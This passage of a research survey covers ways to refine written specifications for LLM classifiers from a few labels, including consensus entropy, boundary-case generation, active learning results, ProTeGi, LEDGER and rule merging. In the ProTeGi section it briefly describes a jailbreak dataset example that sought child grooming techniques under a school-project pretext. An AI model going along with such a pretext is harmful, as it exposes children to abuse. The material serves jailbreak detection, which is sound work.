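Li, Mason and colleagues, in *Using RE-LLM Coding Uncertainty to Resolve Codebook Ambiguities*, combine several of these signals in a procedure called CLARIFY. They tried it on nursing students' written reflections about simulated emergencies and other cases. The pilot concerned one category, whether a student was reflecting on checking information to confirm a plan of care. The procedure works as follows:

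1. Three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1) each classify every text ten times. The prompt tells them to explain any ambiguity and to flag verdicts they find uncertain.
2. A firm yes counts as 1 and a firm no as 0. Flagged verdicts count as 0.7 and 0.3.
3. The system averages the scores, first within each model and then across the three, and computes the entropy of the result. The team calls this consensus entropy.
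4. Experts review the six texts with the highest consensus entropy, along with the models' explanations, and settle how each should be classified.
5. The experts revise the codebook, and the models classify everything again. The rounds continue until agreement between the models and the human labels reaches a target of 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha.

In one reflection, a student mentioned being stressed by "med calc", the calculation of a medication dose. The three models' average scores were 0.79, 0.09 and 0.30, and the consensus entropy was close to its maximum of 1. The experts traced the disagreement to a missing rule about how much detail a student had to give. They added a rule that any reflection on such checking counts, even if it only expresses feelings about it. In the next round, all three models scored the text above 0.9.

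Over three rounds, alpha rose from 0.641 to 0.845 on the 36 texts used for revision. On 24 held-out texts, it was 0.741 with the original codebook and 0.941 with the final one. The held-out result is encouraging, but it covers only one category, and with so few texts, two or three changed verdicts could account for much of the gain. The team also did not compare the procedure with reviewing six random texts per round, so the pilot cannot show how much the selection contributed.

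Consensus entropy measures total uncertainty, so it gives the same value when three models each score a text 0.5 as when one gives a firm yes, one a firm no and one 0.5. The system could subtract the uncertainty within each model, using the scores it already has, to isolate the disagreement between models.

### Comparing written interpretations

A committee can show that an offer is disputed without showing why. Another method is to have a language model write several complete versions of the specification, apply each one to the pool and pick out the offers they label differently. For example, one version might cover "gear for sleeping and cooking in a tent" and another "anything people take on a camping trip, including clothing". If they label a jacket differently, the difference in wording suggests what to ask the shopper.

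The comparison also shows how many offers in the pool each difference affects, so the system can skip a difference that affects none.

Applying all sixteen interpretations from the shopper's example to 1,000 offers would take 16,000 verdicts. Using one base version and four others that each reverse a single distinction would take 5,000. This finds the simple cases but can miss offers that depend on a combination of distinctions. For example, if the base version excludes both power stations and van accessories, all five versions reject the under-seat power station, because it counts only if both are allowed.

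Running each version twice helps with offers like the mystery box. If a version's two verdicts differ, the problem is probably the listing and not the specification.

Like reweighting, comparing versions cannot reveal a distinction that none of them contains. There is also little evidence from real classifiers.

### Grouping the pool

All the methods so far depend on some sign of doubt or disagreement. A system can instead sort the pool into kinds of item and show the person some of each, however confident the model is.

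*ScatterShot* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this type, built for GPT-3. Its users chose prompt examples for tasks such as finding dates in sentences and rewriting them in a standard format. People included ordinary dates such as "Oct. 23, 1999" but easily forgot holidays or years written out in words.

ScatterShot groups sentences by their key phrases, which it finds by comparing each labelled input with its output. In "Took a photo today", the word "today" also appears in the output, so it is probably the key phrase. General measures of similarity had worked badly, and one rated that sentence closer to "Saw a photo on Flickr" than to a question about today's yoga class.

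The system then gives each group, or slice, a score:

score = (1 − k/m) × ln n + √(ln i ÷ m)

Here n is the number of items in the slice, m is how many the system has already sampled, k is how many of those the model got right, and i is the current round number. The first part of the score is higher for large slices that the model often gets wrong, and the second is higher for slices with few samples. Suppose that in round 10 the shopper's pool has 40 power stations and 400 tents. The model got one of the two sampled power stations right and all five of the sampled tents right, so the power stations score 2.9 and the tents 0.7. ScatterShot takes one item from each of the five highest-scoring slices and shows it with the model's answer, which the user accepts or corrects.

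In simulations, slicing beat random sampling by about 4 points of F1 at standardising dates and by about 6 points on a text-similarity score at rewriting question-answer pairs. In a separate study, ten graduate students thought 81% of the examples that ScatterShot showed them were worth adding to the prompt, compared with 48% of random ones.

Two things limit its use for a classifier. First, the key-phrase trick needs an output that preserves part of the input, which a label of "in" or "out" does not. The shopper's assistant would need another way to group offers, such as asking a model to name the type of product. Grouping them by brand would put jackets and tents together.

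Second, once the model has been right on 70% of examples in two consecutive rounds, ScatterShot stops showing the user some items. It tries each new item with three prompts that list the examples in different orders. If the three answers agree, it treats the answer as correct and hides the item. This saves effort, but if all three answers make the same mistake, the user doesn't see it and the system counts it as a success when it scores the slice.

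### Inventing boundary cases

The pool may not contain the item that would expose a gap, especially if that kind of item is rare. A language model can invent one. Levi, Brosh and Friedmann (2024), in *Intent-based Prompt Calibration*, combined such generated boundary cases with prompt optimisation, the automatic rewriting of a specification so that a model's verdicts match given labels more closely. The user supplies a short task description and a first prompt, and the system repeats four steps:

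1. Generate. A language model writes varied examples that it expects the current prompt to get wrong, with equal numbers for each label. From the second round, it also sees earlier mistakes and some realistic examples whose style it should copy.
2. Label. A person, or another model, gives the correct answers.
3. Analyse. The system compares the prompt's verdicts with the labels, and a model summarises the main types of mistake.
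4. Rewrite. A model reads that analysis along with recent prompts and their scores, and proposes a new prompt that should score higher.

The loop ends when the score stops improving or the budget runs out.

Levi and colleagues tested it on three ways of classifying IMDb film reviews: whether a review contains a spoiler, whether it is positive or negative, and whether it calls for parental guidance. GPT-4 Turbo supplied all the labels in place of a user, following a long, detailed prompt that the team wrote for each task. Under the spoiler prompt, for example, even a subtle hint about the outcome of a subplot counted as a spoiler.

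The new system was more accurate than two earlier prompt optimisers, OPRO and PE, on all three tasks, and its results varied less from run to run. OPRO and PE learned from real reviews, while the new system started from ten real reviews and generated the rest. Given the question "Does this movie review contain a spoiler?", OPRO mostly rephrased it, but the new system produced a page of criteria that covered indirect hints, much like the hidden prompt.

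The team then removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on the spoiler task with 50 training examples.

| Version of the system | Accuracy with GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| Without generating new cases in each round | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Without invented reviews | 83.3% | 62.6% |
| Without the error analysis | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Invented reviews added 5 points with the stronger model and 10 with the weaker one. With GPT-4 Turbo, the written analysis of mistakes mattered twice as much. Generating new cases in each round with that model added only about 1 point, which is within the noise.

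It is also unclear whether the invented reviews helped because they were near the boundary. Most of the real reviews contained no spoilers, while the invented set and the test set were both balanced. A balanced set of ordinary reviews might have produced some of the same gain.

The simulated user is a bigger limitation. Its preferences came from a written prompt, so a good specification was certain to exist. Its labels were also free of the effects of fatigue and changes of mind, and in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments the same model both judged the reviews and supplied the correct answers. The experiments show that a hidden prompt can be recovered from labels on invented cases. It is harder to recover the preferences of a shopper who has never written them down, and the shopper may find some invented offers too odd to judge.

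### Confident misreadings

Lewis and Gale's warning about relying on a single classifier applies to committees too. If every model accepts waterproof jackets with a probability of 0.99 in every run, the system can't tell from the verdicts that the shopper might disagree.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often language models catch a classifier's confident mistakes. They selected the errors about which Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text, was most confident, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

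Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would also make the models appear wrong on the same examples. But Rao and Callison-Burch suggest another cause, which fits the shopper's case. The human raters may have shared conventions that the written criteria never mentioned. This could explain why Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did on six of the seven datasets that used graded scales.

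The same pattern appears outside language. For *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers and found that all eight agreed on 50.4% of a set of object photographs even though people had disagreed about them. About 50 people labelled each photograph, so one person's mistake was enough to count as disagreement. On photographs of faces, which had at most ten labels each, the share was 33.5%.

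Checking a model for contradictions does not help either. If a model labels a jacket both "camping equipment" and "not camping equipment", one label must be wrong, and a system can detect that without knowing the right answer. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a mistake and make it consistently produce no contradiction.

The most dependable remedy is a random audit, in which the person labels some items that the models did not flag as ambiguous. The number of labels needed depends on whether the mistake is wrongly accepting items or wrongly rejecting them. In the earlier example, the assistant sent the shopper 75 offers, of which 25 were unwanted jackets. A random sample of eight has a 97% chance of including a jacket, and the shopper would probably notice the jackets without any audit. Now suppose that the assistant wrongly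 rejects 25 power stations, which are among 950 rejected offers. The shopper never sees them, and would have to check a little over 100 random rejections for a 95% chance of finding one. Grouping the offers reduces this number. If the assistant sorts the rejected offers into 30 types of product, the shopper only has to check one of each type, provided that power stations form a type of their own.

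Nakamura and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers first classify a small random sample by hand and fix the problems they find, and only then turn to the texts on which models disagree.

Another remedy is to look for counterexamples on purpose. Intent-based Prompt Calibration does this by generating reviews that the current prompt should get wrong. A system could also tell a model to assume that a confident verdict is mistaken and to write the most sensible reading of the specification that would reverse it. For the jacket, the model might suggest that the shopper wants gear and already has enough clothes. This doesn't require the model to doubt its verdict. The drawback is false alarms. A capable model can also find a reason to reject a two-person tent, for example that the shopper already owns one, so someone still has to decide which readings deserve a label.

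## Do chosen examples teach more than random ones?

Finding ambiguous examples takes extra computation and can miss the model's confident mistakes, so it is worth doing only if their labels teach more than labels for random items. In theory, the difference is large. The shopper needed 4 labels for chosen items, compared with about 83 for random ones, assuming the system could already identify which items to label. In experiments, the benefit has ranged from a fivefold saving in labels to none, and labelling random items sometimes worked better.

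### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a classifier has learned from red squares, all in one category, and blue circles, all in the other. It could be sorting by colour or by shape, since the examples fit both rules. Labelling a blue square would show which rule is correct, unlike labelling another red square, because the two rules put a blue square in different categories.

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses this illustration to introduce four experiments. Its classifiers belong to an earlier generation of systems that had no written specification and learned only from labels. But as with the shopper, several rules fit everything the classifier has seen so far.

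They started from pretrained models, which had already learned general features from large collections of images or text. Each model trained on a few labelled items, then followed the same loop as Lewis and Gale's program, picking the items whose most likely label it gave the lowest probability. A second copy of each model received labels for random items.

| Dataset | Task | What could mislead the model | Labels added | Gain in accuracy over random | Random labels needed for each chosen one |
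|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | 95% of training photos show the bird on its usual background | 320 | 11 points | 5 |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife-camera photos | The test has other camera locations and a different mix of species | 1,456 | 9 points | 1.8 |
| Treeperson | Whether a photo contains a person | 90% of training photos with people contain a building, and 90% of the others contain a tree | 320 | 2 points | 1.6 |
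| Amazon reviews | Star rating, from the text | The test has different reviewers | 90 | 1 point | 1.3 |

In the Waterbirds test, half the birds were on the wrong background, so a model that had learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds did badly. Most of the 11-point gain came from these mismatched photos, on which accuracy rose by 25 points on average. About 16 of 320 random training photos would show a mismatch, and the model picked far more. In a smaller trial with 64 added labels, repeated from twelve different starting sets, accuracy averaged 85.6% with chosen examples and 69.9% with random ones.

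On the Amazon reviews, the model favoured rare product categories when choosing examples, even though it had only the review text and no category labels. This is encouraging for the shopper, who hasn't told the assistant that van accessories are a category. However, the benefit was small, at 1 point on average and 2.5 points for the reviewers the model served worst.

Image models of the same design without pretraining did no better with chosen examples than with random ones, or did worse. On Waterbirds, such a model chose photos with water in the background, whichever bird they showed. To identify a landbird on water as informative, a model needs to represent the bird and the background separately. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining provides this ability. The difference they measured was fairly modest for such a large effect on learning. A simple classifier identified the combination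 of bird and background 40% of the time using the pretrained model's features, compared with 31% using the untrained model's features and 25% by guessing.

Tamkin and colleagues tested pretrained models on tissue samples with tumours and satellite images of land use, which look little like the photos used in pretraining. Even with pretraining, labelling chosen examples worked no better than labelling random ones, or worked worse.

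### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples without any retraining. In in-context learning, the examples go into the prompt and the model follows their pattern. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of choosing 16 examples, using 15 models on 24 tasks:

- Random: take any 16 items.
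- Diversity: sort the pool into 16 groups by meaning and take one item from each.
- Uncertainty: take the texts whose wording the model finds most surprising.
- Similarity: for each new item, take the 16 labelled items closest to it in meaning.

Choosing examples by similarity worked best, and diversity usually came second. Uncertainty came last in the main results, although one line of the introduction puts it slightly ahead of random selection. On multiple-choice questions, diversity, uncertainty and random selection scored about the same. The paper shows the scores in charts but doesn't list them.

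The shopper can't use similarity, because it assumes that every item in the pool is labelled or can be. Diversity is practical, and its second-place ranking is consistent with the result for ScatterShot, which also sampled by groups.

Li and colleagues, whose study of ways to learn what people want supplied the tennis example, also compared random, uncertainty and diversity sampling. They found no significant difference, though diversity sampling perhaps did slightly better. The comparison covered only article recommendations. GPT-4 played invented readers, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, and each reader answered up to five questions.

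This is weak evidence that choosing examples makes no difference. To save money, the team had first cut the pool to a few hundred varied articles, which gave random sampling some of the benefit of diversity sampling. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the team used an older model, text-davinci-003, to identify uncertain articles. The team tested only random sampling (30 participants) and diversity sampling (31 participants) with real people.

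The more recent *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026) describes a method that puts labelled examples in a classifier's prompt. It compares three ways of picking the examples on six datasets and gives exact scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy, six datasets | AG News | SST-5 | CB | Average without CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.06% | 82.42% | 51.45% | 78.57% | 70.76% |
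| Most uncertain | 70.49% | 87.62% | 53.98% | 69.64% | 70.66% |
| Least uncertain | 73.81% | 84.90% | 51.90% | 83.93% | 71.79% |

The easiest examples did best on average, and the hardest (most uncertain) ones did worse than random ones. But that second result depends almost entirely on one dataset, CB. The percentages for CB match 44, 39 and 47 correct answers out of 56, so a few answers may account for the difference. Without CB, the hardest examples did as well as random ones, and on AG News, a set of news articles, they did clearly better. The averages don't support a general rule in either direction, and *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the best way to select examples for a prompt as an open question.

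### How rare the deciding cases are

Much of the disagreement between these results probably comes from how often random selection picks up useful examples. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by making versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 95% of the photos had matching backgrounds, keeping the proportions of landbirds and waterbirds the same. As mismatched photos became rarer, accuracy fell much further when the photos to label were selected at random than when they were chosen.

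Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, found a similar pattern on Amazon reviews. A simulated user labelled 200 reviews, ten at a time, and the classifier retrained after each batch. The F1 scores below are averaged over 100 runs.

| Question about the review | Share of reviews that belong | 200 random labels | 200 uncertain labels | All 10,000 labels |
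|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the product a film or TV show? | 6% | 0.258 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Is it a book? | 25% | 0.829 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| Did it get five stars? | 62% | 0.814 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| Is the purchase verified? | 78% | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.893 |

The gain shrinks from 0.41 to 0.01 as the category becomes more common. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so rarity may not explain the whole decline. Still, plain keyword search recovered much of the advantage on the rarest category. Whenever too few of the labelled reviews belonged to the category, the simulated user searched for words such as "Oscar" or "actress", and random sampling from the results reached an F1 of 0.595.

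This limits what we can predict from the table about a written specification. Part of the advantage of chosen examples came from finding any film reviews at all, but a language model with a specification can already find the obvious members of a category. The shopper's assistant can already recognize a tent but needs labels for jackets and van accessories, so the benefit of choosing examples depends on how rare those items are rather than on how rare camping equipment is.

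The number of labels matters too. If a distinction decides the label for a share f of the pool, the chance that n randomly chosen items include at least one of those cases is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of the pool that the distinction decides | 5 random labels | 20 random labels | 100 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 92% |
| 0.25% | 1% | 5% | 22% |

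Choosing examples helps little in the top row, because random labels soon reveal the distinction anyway. In the middle row, it should help a great deal with 5 or 20 labels but not much with 100. The bottom row has the most room for improvement, but a system that chooses examples may also miss such rare items, and each one affects few verdicts.

The null result from Li and colleagues fits the top row. Across the test questions in their three domains, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77% to 23% split. When readers differ this much on ordinary items, a reader's label for almost any article is informative, so five random articles may be as good as five chosen ones. The shopper's case is different because a random offer is usually a clear case, such as a tent or a toaster.

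### Whether the model retrains

The effect of labelling an uncertain item also depends on how the system uses the label. When a classifier retrains on the label, its boundary shifts, and the retrained model determines which items are uncertain in the next round. Margatina and colleagues chose all 16 examples at once, so no label could influence a later choice.

When a classifier is retrained on the new labels, chosen examples tend to improve it more than random ones, though often by small amounts. In *Human-Machine Co-Boosted Bug Report Identification with Mutualistic Neural Active Learning* (2026), a classifier that identifies bug reports did better on every performance measure with chosen examples than with random ones. In a benchmark from *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), final accuracy was 61.9% with random selection, 62.8% with the disagreement formula from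 Houlsby and colleagues, and 63.4% with least-confidence selection. Gains of one or two points are probably more typical than the 11-point gain on Waterbirds.

Besides its label, an example in a prompt shows the model what the items look like, what the answers look like and what a typical member of each category is. A hiking jacket marked "in" is a poor guide to what is typical. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) tested prompts with a single example and found that some examples made the model less accurate than it was with none. The paper also tried to predict good examples from the model's internal activity, but the correlation with performance never exceeded 0.33.

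A written specification is a third case. If the shopper rejects the jacket, an editor can add the general rule "no clothing" to the prompt without including the jacket itself. The example doesn't have to be typical, because it is only used to correct the rule. This is a reason to expect borderline items to be more useful for revising a specification than for demonstrating a task, but neither set of experiments tests this.

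Strong pretrained models may also have less to learn from examples. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little to no benefit from active selection when training language models on people's preferences between answers, and gives the models' existing knowledge as one reason. It tested only one selection method, and not on classification. With a classifier specification, existing knowledge lets the model get ordinary cases right without labels, which leaves less room to improve overall accuracy, but it may also help the model recognise unusual cases.

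### What the uncertainty is about

"Uncertainty" refers to different measurements in these studies. Margatina and colleagues measured how surprising a text was, because they could not get label probabilities from their models in the usual way. An oddly worded advertisement for a tent would score high even though a tent is clearly camping equipment, while a plain listing for a hiking jacket would score low, whether or not it was clear that the jacket counts. Their result is therefore weak evidence about items whose label is in doubt.

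Margatina and colleagues found that the least surprising examples worked better than the most surprising ones in the smaller models they tested. The largest GPT model they tested, with 20 billion parameters, began to benefit from surprising examples. Even that model is far weaker than current ones, so the ranking could well be different today.

How much a label teaches about an uncertain example depends on why the classifier is unsure. In the Waterbirds experiment, the classifier was unsure about a landbird on water because two rules gave different answers, and a label showed which rule the task required. With tissue samples, a model may be unsure because it cannot interpret the image. A fair test for written specifications would therefore have to include choosing examples on which interpretations of the specification disagree, and none of the experiments with prompts did this.

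### Which labels cost extra

The way examples are chosen can change the total work, even when the number of labels is the same. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) simulated labelling for a system that sorts CVs for a hiring committee. Four ways of choosing CVs to label, each run from 20 random starting points, produced models of almost the same quality. But uncertainty sampling raised the committee's total effort to 81.7% of the pool, compared with 69.1% when CVs were chosen at random and 65.3% with no labels.

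The difference arose because 82% of the CVs that uncertainty sampling selected were irrelevant. A committee has to read good candidates' CVs anyway, so labelling them adds little work, but it could have skipped the poor ones. Likewise, the shopper loses nothing by labelling a tent they wanted to see. However, uncertainty sampling was the only method that never dropped a relevant CV, while random labelling missed 3% to 4% of them.

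Choosing examples can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Levonian and colleagues found that when uncertainty sampling chose the reviews to label, the F1 score estimated from those reviews was more than 0.1 too low on three of the four tasks after 200 labels. A user who trusted that estimate might give up on a classifier that worked. Random sampling gave the least biased estimates.

### Tests with written rules

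*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing example selection with rules that people write themselves. Users sorted news articles into four categories by grouping phrases and assigning each group to a category. The software could then highlight articles for which a trained model's predictions were uncertain, the rules conflicted or no rule applied. Users could correct the labels or improve the rules.

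Eighteen people took part in three groups. One group browsed the articles in order or picked them arbitrarily, and its accuracy levelled off. Participants said they kept seeing articles their rules already covered. A second group had the highlighting and reached higher accuracy. The third group also had suggestions from a language model, and its accuracy was higher still.

The second group's advantage is promising, but highlighting may not have caused all of it. That group also had a map of all the articles, coloured by label, which could have helped people spot gaps even without the highlighting. The groups were small, and browsing in order is not the same as random sampling. The software also matched the phrases literally, whereas a language model would have interpreted them.

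Work on prompt optimisation has mostly focused on how to rewrite prompts rather than how to choose examples. The optimiser in *From Errors to Rules* (2026) turns a classifier's mistakes into written rules, using random batches of 20 labelled items. It usually finds its best prompt within three to five batches, or 60 to 100 labels, in addition to a validation set. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) compares selection methods and describes itself as the first work to do so for prompt optimisation. However, it selects examples to score candidate prompts, not to find out what a specification's author wants.

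None of these results isolates the effect of choosing labels for a written specification. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. Each participant writes a specification for a filter they actually want, before seeing the pool.
2. The participant labels 200 random items as a held-out test set.
3. Four methods each pick ten other items from the same pool: random selection, one item from each of ten groups, lowest confidence, and greatest disagreement between written interpretations.
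4. The participant labels all 40 in shuffled order, without knowing which method picked which item.
5. The same editing model revises the original specification separately with each set of ten labels. It also produces a version without any labels, to show how much comes from tidier wording.
6. The researchers compare the F1 scores of all the versions on the test set.

Repeating step 5 with only the first five labels from each method would show whether the advantage depends on the number of labels. The test set also needs extra items, because a distinction that determines the label for 2.5% of the pool would matter for only about five of 200 random offers. The researchers should draw the extra items by product type and report them separately. Drawing them by model disagreement would favour the method that selects its training items that way.

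Suppose the difference in F1 between two methods varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need

7.84 × (0.15 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 71 participants

The main weakness of this design is that a jacket picked by one method may change how the participant thinks about an item picked by another. Giving each person only one method would avoid that, but each of the four groups would need about 140 participants if F1 itself varied by 0.15 between people.

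## How do labels become a better written specification?

When the shopper taps "out" for the £15 pop-up castle, the label settles that offer, but its effect on the rest of the catalogue depends on how the assistant uses it. The assistant can put the labelled castle in the prompt as an example, turn the label into a written rule, or keep it as a test that every later version of the specification must pass.

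### One label, three uses

Suppose the shopper has confirmed that the castle should be rejected because it is a toy. The assistant currently accepts the four offers below, but the shopper wants only the beach shelter and the sleeping bag.

| New offer | With the castle as an example | With the rule "no toys" |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up pirate ship for a bedroom | Probably out | Out |
| Pop-up beach shelter for adults | Possibly out, by mistake | In |
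| Plastic toy stove | Probably still in | Out |
| Child's sleeping bag | Probably in | In |

A labelled example applies to other items that resemble it. A label on the castle would therefore extend to the pirate ship, but also to the beach shelter, which pops up too. A written rule applies to whatever fits its wording, so it covers the toy stove even though a stove looks nothing like a castle.

A test can reveal errors introduced by later edits to the specification, though it doesn't change any verdict itself. If the shopper adds "include anything that pitches in seconds", for instance, the classifier could include the castle again. Running the new version on the castle would expose the problem before the shopper saw any results.

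*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that limits how widely each labelled example applies. Each post in its library of labelled posts has its own similarity threshold, and counts towards the decision on a new post only if the two are at least that similar. The threshold is chosen by checking how many known violations it would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. Suppose the castle's similarity is 0.9 to the pirate ship, 0.8 to the beach shelter and 0.6 to the toy stove. A threshold of 0.85 would catch the pirate ship but not the shelter, while any threshold low enough to catch the stove would also catch the shelter.

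A rule applies to more items than an example does, so a mistaken rule does more damage. If the shopper hasn't given a reason for excluding the castle, storing it as an example is safer than guessing at "nothing under £20". Keeping the castle as a test is useful in either case, but passing that test proves little, because a rule written to exclude the castle will nearly always do so. Only new items can show whether the rule generalises.

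### ProTeGi: from mistakes to edits

Prompt optimisation automates the step from labels to new wording. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced an influential version called ProTeGi. It works like this:

1. Collect errors. The system runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 labelled items and sorts its mistakes into groups of four.
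2. Describe the flaw. A language model reads the prompt and one group of mistakes, and gives four reasons why the prompt could have failed.
3. Propose edits. For each reason, the model rewrites the prompt to fix the problem. It also paraphrases each rewrite twice.
4. Score the candidates. The system tries a random eight of the new prompts on labelled items, and keeps the four prompts with the best F1 scores.
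5. Repeat. The next round starts from those four prompts, for up to six rounds.

The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers slightly in the direction that reduces error. In ProTeGi, the written criticism supplies the direction. For the castle, the criticism might be that the prompt "does not separate equipment from toys".

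Scoring prompts uses most of the computation, so the system runs more trials on the prompts that are doing well. With an average of 25 trials per prompt, this method reached an F1 of 0.83 on one task, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number of trials.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on hate speech, false statements, Arabic sarcasm and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its rules. The starting prompts, such as "Is the following text hate speech?", were engineers' quick first drafts. ProTeGi improved on them by 15.3% on average and 31% at best. But it was only 3.9% better than a method that paraphrased prompts without looking at any mistakes and kept the best ones. Much of the gain seems to have come from trying many wordings and scoring them, rather than from criticising the prompts based on their mistakes. The main experiments used a model from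 January 2023, so criticism may contribute more or less with newer models.

The criticism can also mislead the editor. One message labelled a jailbreak in the dataset asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming. The new prompt would catch that message but no longer asked about jailbreaks. Scoring on other labelled items should eliminate such an edit, and a person who read it would reject it immediately.

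### LEDGER: fixing errors without breaking correct verdicts

An edit that seems sensible can introduce new errors. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave a language model the mistakes a classifier had made under a hate speech policy and had it write ten rules to correct them. On 500 new posts, the rules corrected 89 wrong verdicts but made 96 correct ones wrong. The shopper could have the same problem with "nothing for indoor use", which excludes the castle but also the power station advertised for power cuts at home.

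Their own system, LEDGER, leaves the official policy unchanged and learns a separate "playbook" of about ten rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. It uses another 100 to 200 examples to choose between versions of the playbook. Each rule specifies when it applies and when it does not. For example, under one rule for consumer contracts, a clause letting users close their own accounts is fair unless it also caps the company's liability. In each section of the policy, the classifier checks the exceptions before the rules that define a violation.

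The classifier also has to name the rule behind each verdict. LEDGER uses these citations to count how many errors each rule fixed and how many correct verdicts it broke, and then does one of three things:

- Lock: it keeps a rule unchanged if at least 80% of the verdicts citing it are right and at least 80% of the corrections and new errors it causes are corrections. The rule must also cause no net increase in false alarms about protected groups.
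- Prune: it usually deletes a rule that no verdict cites, or one that breaks more than it fixes without reducing those false alarms.
- Repair: it rewrites the remaining rules, mostly by tightening the statement of when they do not apply.

The scores below are F1 averaged over three categories, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Test | Policy alone | Policy and playbook | Verdicts fixed | Verdicts broken |
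|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (500 posts) | 58.9 (54.3–63.1) | 68.4 (64.1–72.2) | 79 | 37 |
| Implied social bias (350 posts) | 69.5 (64.4–74.5) | 73.7 (68.6–78.4) | 49 | 25 |
| Unfair contract terms (350 clauses) | 74.9 (70.1–79.4) | 86.0 (82.1–89.7) | 46 | 9 |

The playbooks worked for more than one model. The hate speech playbook was developed without GLM-5.2, but it raised that model's score by 15 points without any changes. This suggests that the rules add information missing from the policy and don't just correct one model's tendencies.

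LEDGER may not need all its components. Badhe and Tiwari also tried rewriting the whole playbook in each round, with some of the correctly classified posts in view. On hate speech this scored 67.1, close to LEDGER's 68.4, and turned only 27 correct verdicts wrong. Most of the benefit there may come from checking new rules against cases that were already right. LEDGER led by more on implied bias, 73.7 to 70.6, but on that test it wrongly labelled 5 of 27 harmless posts about protected groups as hateful, up from 2 with the policy alone.

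The model that wrote the rules also saw the human annotators' notes where the datasets included them. It might write worse rules from labels alone, because a label such as "out" doesn't include the reason an example was excluded.

A shopper won't label 240 offers, but two of LEDGER's ideas work on a small scale. Keeping learned rules apart from the original sentence makes a bad rule easy to remove, and stating each rule's limits makes the classifier less likely to apply it too broadly. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar procedure for annotators' instructions. A model turns each pattern of errors into one "if/then" rule that has an explicit exclusion and doesn't mention particular words from the examples. When the model adds the rule to the guidelines, its prompt includes known-correct cases whose labels must not change. For the castle,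 the rule might be "If an item only imitates camping gear, reject it. This does not apply to working gear in children's sizes."

### Merging a new case into the existing rules

If every label added a sentence to the specification, thirty labels would give the shopper thirty rules, many overlapping. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ANT-OR that avoids this by merging new cases into existing rules.

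When the classifier mislabels an item, ANT-OR finds two similar items that it labelled correctly and asks a language model what separates them from the mistake. The castle, for instance, might appear beside two real tents. The answer becomes a candidate rule, and the system searches for an existing rule that resembles it. If it finds one, a model merges the two, treating the new case as support, a supplement, a correction or an extension. Here is how that could work for "no toys":

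| Relation to the rule | New label from the shopper | Merged rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Plastic stove: out | No toys |
| Supplement | Doll-sized sleeping bag: out | No toys, including doll-sized gear |
| Correction | Working lantern from a toy shop: in | No toys, unless they work as camping gear |
| Extension | Child's park ranger costume: out | No toys or costumes |

ANT-OR keeps only rules that have taken part in at least two merges, which filters out rules based on one odd case. This threshold would be too strict for a shopper who labels one item of each kind, because it would discard nearly all the rules learned from their labels.

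The experiments also compare rules and examples fairly directly. Ke and colleagues used 200 labelled training items for each task and counted a verdict as correct if at least two of five human annotators had chosen it. Accuracy on four text tasks averaged 71.8% for the full system, 68.1% without the learned rules and 69.5% without the retrieved examples. Both helped on average, rules slightly more than examples. On sorting billing scenarios, though, the system was slightly more accurate without the examples (93.5%) than with them (92.6%).

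Rule collections also need occasional cleaning. *RuleChef* (2026) stores its rules as text patterns that people can edit. A language model periodically reviews how each rule has performed, merges near-duplicates, deletes rules that hurt more than they help, and narrows those that cause many false alarms.

### Transluce's refinement agent

An editor can also ask about the cases that a label leaves unclear. Transluce built this into Docent, its tool for searching records of AI systems' actions. A refinement agent read a sample of records and turned the user's description into a draft rubric. In a chat, it explained how it had interpreted the description, pointed out edge cases and asked questions. The user's replies then changed the rubric.

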